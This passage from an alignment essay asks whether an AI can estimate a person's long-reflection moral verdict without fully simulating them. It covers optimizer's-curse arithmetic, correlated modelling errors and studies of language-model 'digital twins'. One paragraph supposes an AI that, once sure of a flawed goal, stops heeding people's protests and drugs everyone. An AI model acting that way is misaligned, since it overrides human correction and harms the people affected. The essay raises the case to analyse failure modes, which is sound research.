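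All of these guarantees concern the long run. Changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor, so its prices could be nonsense for the first billion days. An AI that has to decide on a particular day has no guarantee about its beliefs on that day. The paper's convergence bounds are poor, and the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently. It also can't choose which questions to work on, so it can't concentrate on Ruth's verdict and ignore the digits of π. Garrabrant and his colleagues call it "ultimately impractical".

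Another limitation affects open-ended reflection in particular. Suppose that Ruth could reflect forever, and consider the claim "from year 300 onwards, Ruth never changes her mind about the ban". The claim covers infinitely many years, so ideally a reasoner's confidence in it would approach certainty as the reasoner checked more and more of them and found no change. No program can do this for all claims of that form and also hold beliefs that are logically consistent in the limit. A logical inductor could therefore check year after year forever and never become sure of some of these claims.

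The theorem therefore gives the reply only limited support. It shows that a machine can assign sensible probabilities to the results of computations it hasn't finished, and that it can believe a result before it can prove it. But the market in the example learned about Ruth's opinions from simulated hours that had finished, and it would have no such results for her 500th year.

### When a good predictor costs as much as the answer

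In an online exchange with Christiano, another researcher argued that an AI with a goal like the one Christiano proposed would be infeasible to build. The argument uses a theory of *optimal predictors*, programs whose estimates of a function are about as good as any efficient program could produce. Every function has an optimal predictor. But in general the predictor needs *advice*, extra information supplied in advance, and producing that advice can take as much computing as the function itself.

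A tide table is an example of advice. A sailor who has one can look up the next high tide in a few seconds, but someone had to calculate the table first. There is also a small table that lists Ruth's final verdicts on the thousand most important questions, and an AI that had it could answer them instantly. But it may be impossible to write that table without simulating her reflection. So the critic thought the obstacle was the computing that the AI's builders would need, more than what the AI itself would need, though an AI that improves itself is largely its own builder.

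Some functions don't need advice, because examples of questions with their correct answers are easy to produce. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number is hard, but anybody can multiply two primes and write down the product with its factors. A program can then learn from any number of these examples. The critic calls such functions "generatable", and their predictors need no advice to do as well as any efficient program. Ruth's verdict after 500 years doesn't seem to be generatable, because each example would require a complete run of her reflection.

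The critic also considered how much computing a very powerful predictor would save. Let T be the number of operations needed to run the simulation. If a predictor without advice existed for all problems that take exponential time, the number of operations the AI needed would grow only as a fixed power of log T. At the roadmap's spiking level, 500 years of Ruth's thought take about 1.6 × 10²⁸ operations, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is about 94. Even 94³ is less than a million. But the critic thought such a predictor probably doesn't exist. A predictor for an easier class of problems would need some known structure in the simulation to exploit, and the critic saw none in Christiano's design.

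Christiano agreed that no technique known at the time could build an AI with a goal defined so abstractly, but he did not accept that it was impossible in principle, because people can pursue such goals. If someone described an elaborate process of reflection, far too complicated to simulate, and asked Ruth to act as it would recommend, she could make a serious attempt without any proofs about its outcome. Meanwhile, she could look after her health and save money as well as anybody else. Christiano thought this would be good enough, because the AI has to perform very well only on intermediate tasks, such as gathering resources, where it can see whether it is succeeding.

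The critic answered that people can pursue only very special goals of this type, because human intuition about mathematics comes from experience with statements that have short proofs or refutations and might be worthless for other statements. They disagree partly because the critic wanted a guarantee that the AI's estimates would be as good as possible, while Christiano would settle for an honest attempt. An honest attempt by Ruth would probably avoid killing everyone, but we would learn little from it about population ethics.

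An optimal predictor isn't necessarily accurate, either. Christiano's example was a person who is very unhappy if a document contains a secret message disguised as random data. Suppose that one in a hundred of the notices an AI could post around the city contains such a message, and that Ruth would condemn those notices if she knew. If the disguise is good enough, no efficient program can tell the bad notices from the others. The best available estimate is then that Ruth has a 1% chance of condemning each notice, which doesn't help the AI choose between them. This kind of disguise depends on functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which most computer scientists believe exist, though nobody has proved it. Learning more about Ruth's opinions would not help, because the AI already knows what she thinks about secret messages.

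### Is a person's final moral view a computation without shortcuts?

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram introduced the term *computational irreducibility* in the 1980s for processes whose results nobody can find much faster than by following every step. His best-known candidate, Rule 30, starts with a row of cells that are all white except for a black one in the middle. The colour of each cell in the next row depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. The new cell is black if the left-hand neighbour is black and the other two cells are white, or if the left-hand neighbour is white and at least one of the other two is black. To find the colour of the middle cell in the millionth row by following the rule, a computer has to fill in up to about 10¹² cells. Nobody has found a formula that gives the answer directly or proved that none exists.

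Mathematicians have proved limits on how quickly some other problems can be solved. For instance, a program can solve certain problems in about n³ steps, where n is the length of the question, but no program can always solve them in about n² steps. So it would be wrong to assume that a clever enough AI can find a shortcut for everything.

But some features of a computation can be easy to forecast even if its details are irreducible. In long runs of Rule 30, about half of the cells in the middle column are black, so 50% is a good estimate of the chance that the millionth is black. Wyeth's remark that one pretty much has to execute a mind to evaluate its values exactly could be true in the same limited sense.

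Whether the AI can predict Ruth's final view without simulating her probably depends on the question. The path of a marble dropped into a bowl is hard to calculate, but the marble ends up at the bottom from almost any starting point. Ruth's view that people shouldn't be massacred may be like this, because many different lines of thought lead back to it. If her view on population depends on which argument she hears first, it is more like a marble that falls through rows of pins and lands in one of many slots. The AI can estimate how often marbles land in each slot, but it can't predict where this one will land without following every bounce. But in that case none of the possible answers is the correct one, as with her verdicts with and without coffee.

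The reply is harder to defend if Ruth would reliably reach a particular answer, but only after discovering an argument that nobody has thought of yet. Her answer would then deserve attention, and an AI that guessed it from her early opinions could be confident and wrong. Something similar has happened in mathematics. The logarithmic integral is a function that gives a good estimate of how many primes lie below a number, and in every case that anyone has checked, the estimate is slightly too high. Yet the mathematician J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low for infinitely many numbers. Checking more cases would have strengthened the mistaken belief that it is always too high. An AI that extrapolated from an hour of Ruth's thought to 500 years could make the same mistake, though this is less likely for her objections to mass murder than for her opinions on population ethics, because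 people have tested such objections against far more arguments.

### Why predicting Ruth can take more work than simulating her

The reply assumes that forecasting Ruth's verdict takes less computing than simulating her. Wyeth argues that prediction can be the harder task, which seems to reverse this assumption. Estimating the probability of a single fifty-fifty answer to within about a percentage point takes about 2,500 simulation runs.

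The number of runs needed grows quickly when the forecast has to take earlier events into account. Suppose Ruth has answered twenty yes-or-no questions, each of which she could easily have answered either way, and a forecaster wants the probability that she will say yes to the next one. The simplest method is to run the simulation many times, discard every run in which the simulated Ruth gave different answers from the real one, and count the yeses in the rest. About one run in 2²⁰, or roughly a million, will match all twenty answers, so the forecaster needs about 2.6 billion runs to get 2,500 that match. Better methods waste fewer runs, but they too tend to become impractical as the number of details to match increases.

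Wyeth raised this because of how people train imitators. The trainers know only what Ruth did. If the imitator does something else, they can't tell whether it made a mistake or did something she might equally well have done. So they score it on the probability it gave to her real action, which means it has to learn the harder task.

Wyeth notes that the gap disappears for a deterministic agent, whose state and surroundings completely fix what it does. The designers of a defining computation can always make it deterministic by writing a fixed list of random numbers into the program. Christiano's definition would then have a single result, and the AI's uncertainty about it would be purely logical. Running the program once would produce that result, so a correct forecast could never require more than one run.

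An AI also doesn't need precise probabilities for most decisions. Suppose the definition leaves room for chance, and the simulated Ruth would oppose a law in 90% of runs. If the AI ran the simulation nine times and went with the majority, it would get her usual verdict wrong less than once in a thousand attempts. Wyeth's argument is therefore a good reason to expect trouble in training imitators, but a weaker reason to think an AI can't estimate the output of a fixed program.

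### A claimed proof that nobody can learn human behaviour from data

Most of what an AI could know about Ruth without simulating her would come from data on how she and other people behave. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have proved that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, which roughly means that the computing required grows unmanageably fast as situations become more complicated. If they were right, their result would seriously undermine both the reply and Hibbard's learning agent.

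The theorem concerns a problem they call AI-by-Learning. A learner receives examples of situations and of what people did in them. It has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε

Here s is a new situation, A(s) is what the program does in it, B_s is the set of suitable behaviours, and B is the set of all available behaviours. The fraction is the success rate of picking at random. If a customer complains about stale bread and Ruth could give ten replies, two of them suitable, random choice succeeds 20% of the time. The program has to beat random choice by a margin, ε, which may shrink as situations get longer, but not too fast. This is a very low standard for human-like behaviour, so a proof that no learner could meet it would be remarkable.

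To prove it, van Rooij and her colleagues used another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The task is to look at examples with yes-or-no labels and say which of two cases holds, given a promise that one of them does. Either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. If a good learner for AI-by-Learning existed, anyone could solve Perfect-vs-Chance by running it on the examples and testing the program it found on new ones. Success would show that the labels are predictable. Computer scientists know that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so the learner can't exist.

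Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this argument. The argument's informal explanation uses examples from human behaviour, but its proof allows examples from any source that a reasonably fast program could imitate. The proof shows that no learner succeeds with every such source, which computer scientists have known in outline since the 1980s. A learner could fail with some of these sources and still succeed with people.

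Guerzhoy supports this by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same and appears to show that no machine can learn to classify those photographs, yet machines have done so since 2012. The same kind of substitution would appear to show that it is intractable to learn whether an image is darker or lighter than medium grey. Guerzhoy points out that human behaviour and the situations people face have a great deal of structure. Someone who plays chess, for example, nearly always makes legal moves. Learning systems also have built-in tendencies that may suit a particular kind of data, as some neural networks suit images.

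One could try to repair the proof by finding some human behaviour that can't be learned. People can follow complicated procedures with pen and paper, and some procedures produce output that nobody can predict without a key. If Ruth encoded her recipes using a secret list of random numbers, no amount of data would let an AI predict the coded text. But Guerzhoy doubts that such cases are interesting, and we couldn't infer from this one whether Ruth's opinions are predictable. He doesn't claim to have proved that machines can learn human behaviour in general.

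The part of the theorem that still holds is a worst-case result that no general method can learn from every possible source of data. The designers therefore can't rely on a guarantee that covers every defining computation they might write. Whether an AI can know the result for actual people without running the simulation is an empirical question, and the theorem doesn't make success less likely.

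Christiano's simulated person, Ruth, is a less ordinary case because she has an unlimited computer. Guerzhoy mentions cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can learn to predict the output from examples, and notes that nobody has shown that human behaviour works this way. Ruth could make her behaviour work this way by hashing the result of a calculation with 10¹⁰⁰ steps to settle a difficult question. But she would know that an AI with far less computing power has to anticipate her answer, so she would have a good reason not to. She might instead choose an answer that is easy to predict, such as an instruction to keep people safe and consult the living.

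## How accurate a model of a person has to be

An AI that only estimates Ruth's verdict still needs some model of her. Premise 2 of the cost objection is that this model has to reproduce her thinking. Defenders of coarse models reply that the AI needs only her judgements, and that a much simpler program might supply them with little computation. Whether they are right depends on how many mistakes are acceptable. Far more are acceptable in an AI that advises Ruth about suppliers than in one that searches a million plans for the best.

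### Why a coarse model might be enough

A friend of Ruth's can predict that she would refuse to sell the bakery to a chain, though he knows nothing about her synapses. Much of her brain activity has little to do with such questions. The cerebellum, for example, contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons and mainly coordinates movement. Predicting some judgements requires hardly any knowledge of the individual. Almost everyone objects to poisoning the city's water and would probably still object after long reflection, so an AI could predict Ruth's opinion of that plan without having met her.

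A capable AI could also use a detailed simulation only for questions where a coarse model leaves it in doubt. Suppose it has 1,000 questions about what Ruth would want, and its coarse model answers 950 of them with at least 99% confidence. Running a full emulation for only the other 50 would take about 5% of the computation needed to emulate her for every question. This works only if the coarse model's confidence is justified, since the AI won't recheck a question it wrongly considers settled. If emulation isn't available yet, the AI has to leave the 50 questions open, and they may include the ones that matter most.

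Wyeth answers the example of friends by saying that friendship is itself detailed mutual simulation. Suppose the friend has had 5,000 conversations with Ruth and remembers ten facts from each. Written down, those 50,000 facts would take a few megabytes, while the roadmap's spiking model of one brain takes 8,000 terabytes, over a billion times as much. So the friend's model of Ruth is detailed in that he knows a lot about her, but it contains almost nothing about her brain.

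However, the friend also has a human brain. To guess how Ruth would feel about losing the bakery, he can imagine losing his own job and then adjust for the differences between them. An AI has no human feelings to consult, so it may need a general model of human psychology, which could take a lot of computing. Friendship therefore shows that predicting Ruth takes little information specific to her, but not that it takes little computing, because the friend is using a whole human brain. This still supports the coarse-model reply, since the hardest part of emulating Ruth was scanning her brain to get the information specific to her. An AI could use one general model for everybody, with a few megabytes of facts about each person.

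### Whether small errors make a different person

The post *Human Minds are Fragile* argues that leaving out neural detail is riskier than it looks, because small physical changes to a brain can transform a person's moral judgement. Its examples include a small dose of LSD and damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, which can make people far more willing to sacrifice one person for the greater good. The post concludes that finding the simplest description of a brain that still behaves like the person may be as hard as teaching an AI values directly.

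Some of the evidence is weaker than the post suggests. The post mentions damage to the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear and aggression, but a commenter pointed out that even if many serial killers have such damage, most people with it may never kill anyone. Another commenter, who described experiments on magnetic stimulation of the brain, said researchers are still poor at predicting how a particular injury will affect an individual.

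Christiano replied that this sensitivity should make it easier to specify a person, since a slightly wrong model will make bad predictions and observers can quickly rule it out. He is right about errors that affect ordinary behaviour. If a model of Ruth were as cold as someone with a frontal injury, a few questions about her daughter would expose it. But observers would miss an error that appears only after centuries of reflection. Christiano also recommended using a rough model only to learn an indirect instruction, such as to ask people when the time comes. A slightly wrong model would be less likely to get such an instruction wrong.

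### Choosing the best of many plans

Suppose Ruth's AI assistant chooses between two flour suppliers every week, and 90% of the time it picks the one she would have preferred. About five bad orders a year cost her a little money, and she can complain about each of them. The same error rate could be disastrous in an AI that looks for the best of a million plans and carries it out, because the plan with the highest rating is especially likely to be one the model overrates.

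In an auction example from the alignment article *Goodhart's Curse*, an item is worth $10 to every bidder, and each bid is $10 plus a random error. The bids are correct on average, but the winner has probably bid too much. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the same thing happens to anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. In their simplest illustration, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average.

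With more options, the effect is larger. Suppose the AI asks 1,000 randomly sampled modelled people to rate each of the million or so versions of the council's law from 0 to 1. Ratings on this scale have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, which occurs when half the people answer 0 and the other half answer 1. The standard error, which measures how far the sample's average typically is from the whole population's, is therefore at most

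0.5 / √1,000 ≈ 0.016

Suppose the whole population would give each of these laws an average rating of 0.60, and the errors for different laws are independent and follow a bell curve. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, calculated that the largest of a million such errors is 4.86 standard errors on average. The AI therefore overestimates the rating of its top law by up to 4.86 × 0.016, or about 0.08, and predicts 0.68 instead of 0.60.

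The overrating grows slowly with the number of plans. For a billion plans, the largest error averages 6.09 standard errors, only a quarter more than for a million. Sampling more people reduces the overrating much faster. With 100,000 people per law, the standard error is a tenth as large, and the AI overrates the winner by less than 0.01.

In this example the mistake does no harm, because all the laws are equally good. A commenter on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* made this point about a similar example, and added that if some options are better than others, someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will be disappointed but will still do better on average than someone who doesn't try to optimize. The disappointment also shrinks as the options' true values differ more. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this when they corrected an error in their original figures.

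The commenter's reassurance holds if the errors are about equally large for every option. *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example where they are not. Five actions are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Another five lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a losing one about nine times in ten and lose about $17 on average, compared with $5 for choosing at random.

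An AI with a coarse model of Ruth is in a similar position. The model rates a slightly different parking rule accurately, because she has lived with many parking rules, but its ratings of a world without cities or ageing could be far too high or too low. If the AI considers many such worlds and trusts all the ratings equally, one of the strange worlds will probably get the highest rating, whether or not Ruth would like it.

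### When all the modelled people make the same mistake

Simulating more people reduces only the errors that differ from person to person. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a yes-or-no question to which 40% of real people would answer yes, but 60% of simulated people do. The range of plausible values is too wide to be useful with six or fewer simulated answers, and by 18 it has narrowed around 60% and no longer includes the correct figure.

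A formula shows how quickly the benefit of extra people runs out. Suppose σ is the typical size of the error in one person's modelled rating, and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The average over n people then has an error with variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

As n grows, only the first term remains. If ρ is 0.1, the average over a billion modelled people is no more accurate than the average over ten people with independent errors. Correlations can be much higher when all the people run on the same underlying model. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), a language model played several characters who checked claims against evidence, and the errors of one pair of characters had a correlation of 0.67 to 0.93, depending on the dataset. At 0.67, the average over any number of people would be no more accurate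 than the average over about one and a half independent people. The correlation for moral judgements might be quite different, but Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, likewise found that adding simulated people did not make up for the variety that their language models lacked.

A shared error can change the AI's choice only if it favours some plans over others. If every modelled person rates every plan 0.1 too high, the ranking stays the same. But suppose the modellers left out fatigue, so the modelled people never mind walking home from a distant car park. Real people would give one version of the law an average rating of 0.55 because it involves long walks, and another version, which involves little walking, 0.62. The modelled people rate the first 0.65 and the second 0.62, so the AI chooses the worse law. Polling models of all eight billion people wouldn't correct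 the error and would only make the AI more confident in its choice.

A search over many laws makes this worse. Suppose each of the twenty optional clauses closes one street, which raises people's average rating by 0.02 because the city is quieter and lowers it by 0.03 because they have further to walk. The models include only the effect of the quiet, so an AI that maximizes the models' rating closes all twenty streets and expects a gain of 0.40, but people's actual rating falls by 0.20. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes a general result of this kind, that under certain conditions leaving any term out of an AI's goal lets the AI score higher while producing worse results. In the earlier calculation, the errors averaged out because they were independent. A participant in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* calls independence "an extremely strong assumption" and mentions,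 as one natural source of error, a part of people's values that a model misses because it never came up in training.

Many shared errors are less serious. *Formalizing the fragility of values* points out that small changes to a description of values usually have small effects, although adding a minus sign is a small change that gives the worst possible outcome. Suppose people would most like a car-free zone with a radius of 1 kilometre, which they would rate 1, and their rating falls by the square of the difference in kilometres from this ideal. If the models put the ideal at 1.1 kilometres, the AI builds a zone that people rate 1 − 0.1², or 0.99. These models are 10% off, but they still represent that a zone can be too large. The models without fatigue don't, so an AI using them would never have a reason to stop closing streets. It therefore seems more important for a powerful AI's models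 to include everything that could make a plan bad than to get each quantity exactly right.

### What the remedies cost

The AI can correct for random errors by distrusting high ratings, especially uncertain ones. Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian method, which moves each estimate towards what one would have expected before seeing it. In its simplest form, it works like this:

adjusted rating = m + (r − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

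Here r is the rating, m is the average worth of plans of this kind, τ is how much their worth typically varies, and σ is the typical error in a rating. Suppose m is 0.5 and τ is 0.1. A strange plan with a rating of 0.9 and a typical error of 0.2 gets an adjusted rating of 0.58. A familiar plan with a rating of 0.7 and a typical error of 0.02 gets 0.69, so the AI prefers the familiar plan.

This method needs good values for m, τ and σ, and *Goodhart's Curse* warns that a search over enough plans will find ones for which those values are badly wrong. The method also doesn't correct for the missing fatigue, because all the modelled people agree that the walk is no trouble, which gives the AI no reason to be uncertain.

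The same article describes how caution based on uncertainty can disappear as the AI learns more. Suppose the designers define human values by some property of human brains, and the definition is slightly wrong. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it treats people's protests as evidence about its goal and stops when they shout. Later it scans a brain in full detail and works out that the definition implies it should give everyone heroin. It is now certain of its goal, so it no longer learns anything from the shouting. More computing power improved the AI's estimate of what the definition implies but did not correct the definition. Designers could build in much more caution, but enough to cover every possible mistake might prevent the AI from acting at all. If the caution made the AI too inconvenient, the programmers would be tempted to turn off the caution in cases that looked safe.

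Limiting the search is another option. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the average of the largest of n errors, in standard errors:

(0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

For 100 laws this comes to 2.5, so an AI that considers only 100 still overrates the best by up to 0.04, half as much as with a million. But it also misses many good laws. If the laws' true ratings follow a bell curve around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of a million would have a true rating of about 0.74, and the best of 100 about 0.63. So if random error is the only problem, the AI loses more than it gains by considering fewer laws.

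Limiting the search makes more sense as a protection against errors that all the models share. The AI might consider only laws similar to ones other cities already have, where real people have had to walk home and have complained about it. *Goodhart's Curse* calls this a conservative strategy, and also discusses mild optimization, in which the AI doesn't push for the highest possible score. Both depend on how well the designers define "similar" or "mild". *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* concludes that an imperfect goal must meet demanding standards to be safe to optimize, though it allows that the standards might be lower for an AI that optimizes only to a limited extent.

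An AI can save computing by screening plans with a coarse model, then correct much of the overrating by testing the leading plans more closely. Rating a million laws with 1,000 simulated people each takes a billion conversations. Asking 100,000 new simulated people about each of the best 100 laws takes another ten million, or 1% more. The standard error for those laws falls to at most 0.0016, and the AI overrates the final winner by no more than about 0.004. It can also use a more detailed model for this second round, perhaps one that includes fatigue. But the coarse model may already have rejected the law that people would have liked best, and the detailed model may also leave things out.

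A list of 100 laws is also short enough to show to living people, though Hibbard was right that they could not rate every possible future. Ruth would notice the walk at once. Her answer would help less with a plan for a world she can hardly imagine, or with a question she would need fifty years to think through. The AI might carry out such plans in steps and ask again after each one. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* proves that, in its model, an AI that pursues one incomplete goal forever eventually leaves people worse off than when it started. In the same model, people benefit, at least in theory, if they can change the goal at regular intervals. Working in steps takes longer than carrying out a whole plan at once, and it fails if a step can't be reversed.

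### Leaving something out as a moral decision

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that leaving hunger out of a model on purpose would be a moral decision, unlike the modellers' accidental omission of fatigue. The post starts from the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful. If people can understand a model of a brain well enough to check its predictions, the modellers almost certainly simplified it. Simplifying is normal in most sciences, but when the model's conclusions will define what is good, the post says, any simplification "becomes a de facto meta-ethical one".

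Modellers who include hunger could still choose to have the simulated person feel it but never make decisions while hungry. The author mentions doing his best thinking on walks or lying face down on a couch. If a simulated Ruth thinks best while kneading dough, the modellers have to decide whether she needs hands, flour and a sense of touch to reach her real opinion about population ethics.

The objection is right that science can't settle all of these choices. If Ruth is harsher towards the poor when she is hungry, someone has to decide whether to count the verdict she gives when hungry. But modellers could find out how many of the choices matter by comparing the model's answers with and without factors such as hunger. If both versions give the same reasons for opposing the ban on cars, leaving hunger out has not changed the answer to that question. The designers would then know where a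 moral decision is necessary, and could make it openly or ask people about it.

It also gives no reason to prefer emulation to coarse models. The technicians who run an emulation of Ruth must decide when to feed her, where she lives and whom she meets. The post grants for the sake of argument that a model could include everything relevant, but argues that running it would still involve moral decisions. A living person's judgement also depends on her meals, so asking the real Ruth on a particular afternoon involves a choice too. Designers face this problem with any method that relies on somebody's judgement, though with a coarse model they may find it harder to notice what they have left out.

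### Small errors over centuries of thought

According to the post, these choices would probably have large effects because the simulation runs for hundreds of subjective years. An error too small to matter in a ten-minute conversation could change what Ruth reads next, whom she argues with and which conclusions she builds on. Current language models have trouble staying consistent through long interactions, as *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) notes, and those interactions are far shorter than a year of reflection.

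A simple calculation shows when such errors would grow. Let d be the gap between the real Ruth's rating of some plan and the model's after t years of reflection. Each year, the model makes a new mistake of size e, and the year's thinking multiplies the existing gap by k:

d(t + 1) = k × d(t) + e

If the model starts out exactly right, and e is 0.01 and always points in the same direction, the result depends almost entirely on k.

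| What a year of reflection does to an existing gap | k | What happens on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Closes a tenth of it | 0.9 | The gap never exceeds 0.1 |
| Leaves it as it was | 1 | The gap covers the whole scale after 100 years |
| Widens it by 3% | 1.03 | The gap covers the whole scale after about 47 years |

If the yearly mistakes pointed in random directions, they would partly cancel. With k equal to 1, the typical gap after 500 years would be 0.01 × √500, or about 0.22, which is still more than enough to change the AI's choice. When k is above 1, a more accurate model helps little. If the yearly mistake were ten times smaller, the gap would take about 116 years to cover the scale instead of 47, still far short of the 500 years the design needs.

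So if reflection amplifies differences, even a very good model of Ruth, or an emulation of her with slight errors, will fail to predict her final view. If reflection reduces differences, a coarse model might succeed. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes the hopeful case as a landscape with a bright beacon on its highest hill. Travellers who have stopped on lower hills see the beacon and walk towards it, so they all reach the same place wherever they started. The paper calls this possible but too uncertain to bet the future on. Without a beacon, a simulated Ruth may stop on a lower hill, and an AI that optimizes for the view she reached there could do things that the real Ruth would hate.

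Convergence could make coarse models accurate enough only if versions of Ruth who began with slightly different opinions came to agree within the time the design allows. They would have to do so regardless of which arguments they met first and of trivial differences in their daily lives. The model would also have to reach the same conclusion as Ruth herself, and it can settle on a stable view without doing so. In the first row of the table, the model's view becomes stable but stays up to 0.1 away from hers, because it makes the same small mistake every year. To bring that gap below 0.01, the modellers would have to reduce the yearly mistake to less than 0.001.

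An AI could test some of these conditions by running many coarse models of Ruth, with small changes to their memories, moods and reading lists, and seeing whether their verdicts converge. If the verdicts differ widely, the AI shouldn't rely on any one model for that question. But if the models all agree because none of them ever gets tired, the AI could mistake agreement caused by this shared omission for real convergence.

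## How well present models predict people's judgements

Language models give the first large-scale test of whether coarse models are accurate enough. A language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it can answer questions in the voice of almost anybody. Researchers describe a person to the model, tell it to fill in a questionnaire as that person would, and compare its answers with the person's own. The model does not reproduce the person's brain, so good results would count against premise 2 of the cost objection.

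The studies test several kinds of prediction, and a model can do well at one and badly at another.

| What the model predicts | Example | Where the correct answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A group average | What share of shopkeepers support the ban on cars | A survey of shopkeepers |
| One person's answer to a familiar kind of question | Whether Ruth supports the ban | Ruth |
| One person's answer to a new kind of question | How Ruth would rate a city where nobody ages | Ruth, once somebody thinks of asking her |
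| One person's judgement after long reflection | What Ruth would think of the ban after fifty years of study | Nobody has it |

Proposals like Christiano's need the judgement after long reflection. Nearly all the evidence concerns the other three.

### Interviews with a thousand people

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions, producing roughly 6,500 words per person. The researchers then gave a language model each person's full transcript and told it to answer as that person. The main test was 177 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers politics, religion, family and other topics. The questions had 3.7 possible answers on average, so random guessing would get 27% right.

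People don't always answer the same question the same way, so the participants took the survey again two weeks later, and the researchers divided the model's accuracy by each person's consistency. Suppose Ruth answers 100 questions and repeats 80 of her answers two weeks later, while the model matches 68 of her original answers. Its score is 68 / 80 = 0.85. The study's headline figure of 85% is the average of these scores. On average, the models matched 68.85% of the participants' original answers, and the participants repeated 81.25% of them.

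A model can also score above 1. If Ruth gives her usual answer to every yes-or-no question 80% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise, her answers on two occasions will match only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A model that always gave her usual answer would match her 80% of the time and score 0.80/0.68, or about 1.18.

Park and colleagues also tested models given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology. These scored 0.71, so the interviews added about 11 correct answers per 100 questions. Some of this gain comes from looking up answers in the interviews. According to a later version of the paper, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, the interviews state the answer to about one question in ten and give some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten.

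The later version uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and adds a test of whether a simulation represents a particular person. In a sample of 200 participants, a simulation given only a person's demographics matched that person on 61% of the answers, but matched a generic simulation, given no information about anyone, on 75%. A simulation given the person's interview and other survey answers matched the person on 73% and the generic simulation on 64%. People agreed with themselves on 80%. With that much information, a simulation does seem to capture something about the individual.

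When money was at stake, the simulations predicted people's choices no better than guessing the average would have. Participants also played five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, predicting the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28. The simulations were off by 0.27 to 0.29, and extra information about the person didn't help. Participants' own choices changed by only 0.21 between sessions, so more accurate predictions were possible.

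### Predicting what a group thinks

A group average should be the easiest target, because predicting it requires no information about any particular person. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested a model trained on survey results. The model correctly predicted the direction in which groups differ 84.3% of the time (a prediction of no difference counted as half right), compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. On questions the researchers had held back, about 4.5 of every 100 predicted answers would have had to move to another option to match the real group. Using the national figure for every group would have made that number 5.6. The model's error was about a fifth lower, but most of its accuracy came from matching the opinion of the country as a whole.

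Models without such survey data can do much worse. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, gave GPT-6-sol profiles of 640 fictional Koreans and had it answer eight policy questions as each of them. For the average demographic group, simulated support for a policy differed from the result of a national survey by 29 percentage points. When the survey showed one group supporting a policy more than another, the simulation got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons and wrong in 51. Five other models did about as badly or worse on direction. The studies differ in country, questions and method, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the survey data, but training on a lot of text evidently isn't enough for a model to predict a public's opinions reliably.

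The simulated Koreans were also too much alike. Two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices 4% to 8% of the time, while two simulated ones did so 46% to 47% of the time. Practically all of the simulated citizens said the government should promote flexible work for parents rather than raise the limit on parental leave benefits, compared with 61% of people in the survey. This would be a serious error in CEV, which lets the AI act only where people's wishes agree, because an AI that consulted these models would find agreement on a question that divides the country.

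Studies of moral judgement have found the same exaggeration. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, describes attempts to replicate the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare. Larger models agree closely with people's overall preferences, such as saving more lives, but apply these preferences almost without exception where people are divided. Their judgements also change with the language of the question. In *Morality is Contextual* (2025), language models alone picked the majority's verdict on a moral scenario only about 30% of the time. A method that also learned from human data how context changes people's verdicts raised this to about 60%. Both figures are for predicting the majority's verdict, so we can't infer from them how well a model would predict Ruth's moral views.

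### Knowing the average is not knowing Ruth

The largest public test of individual prediction uses *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to about 500 questions on personality, reasoning, money and other topics. Participants answered 88 of the questions again about two weeks or more later. Other researchers use the dataset to build "digital twins", which are language models given one person's answers. Accuracy is measured by how close two answers are. If Ruth answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is off by one of six possible steps, so its accuracy is 83%. By this measure, people's repeated answers were 81.7% consistent with their first ones. The twins were 72% accurate on questions they hadn't seen, which is 88% of people's own consistency.

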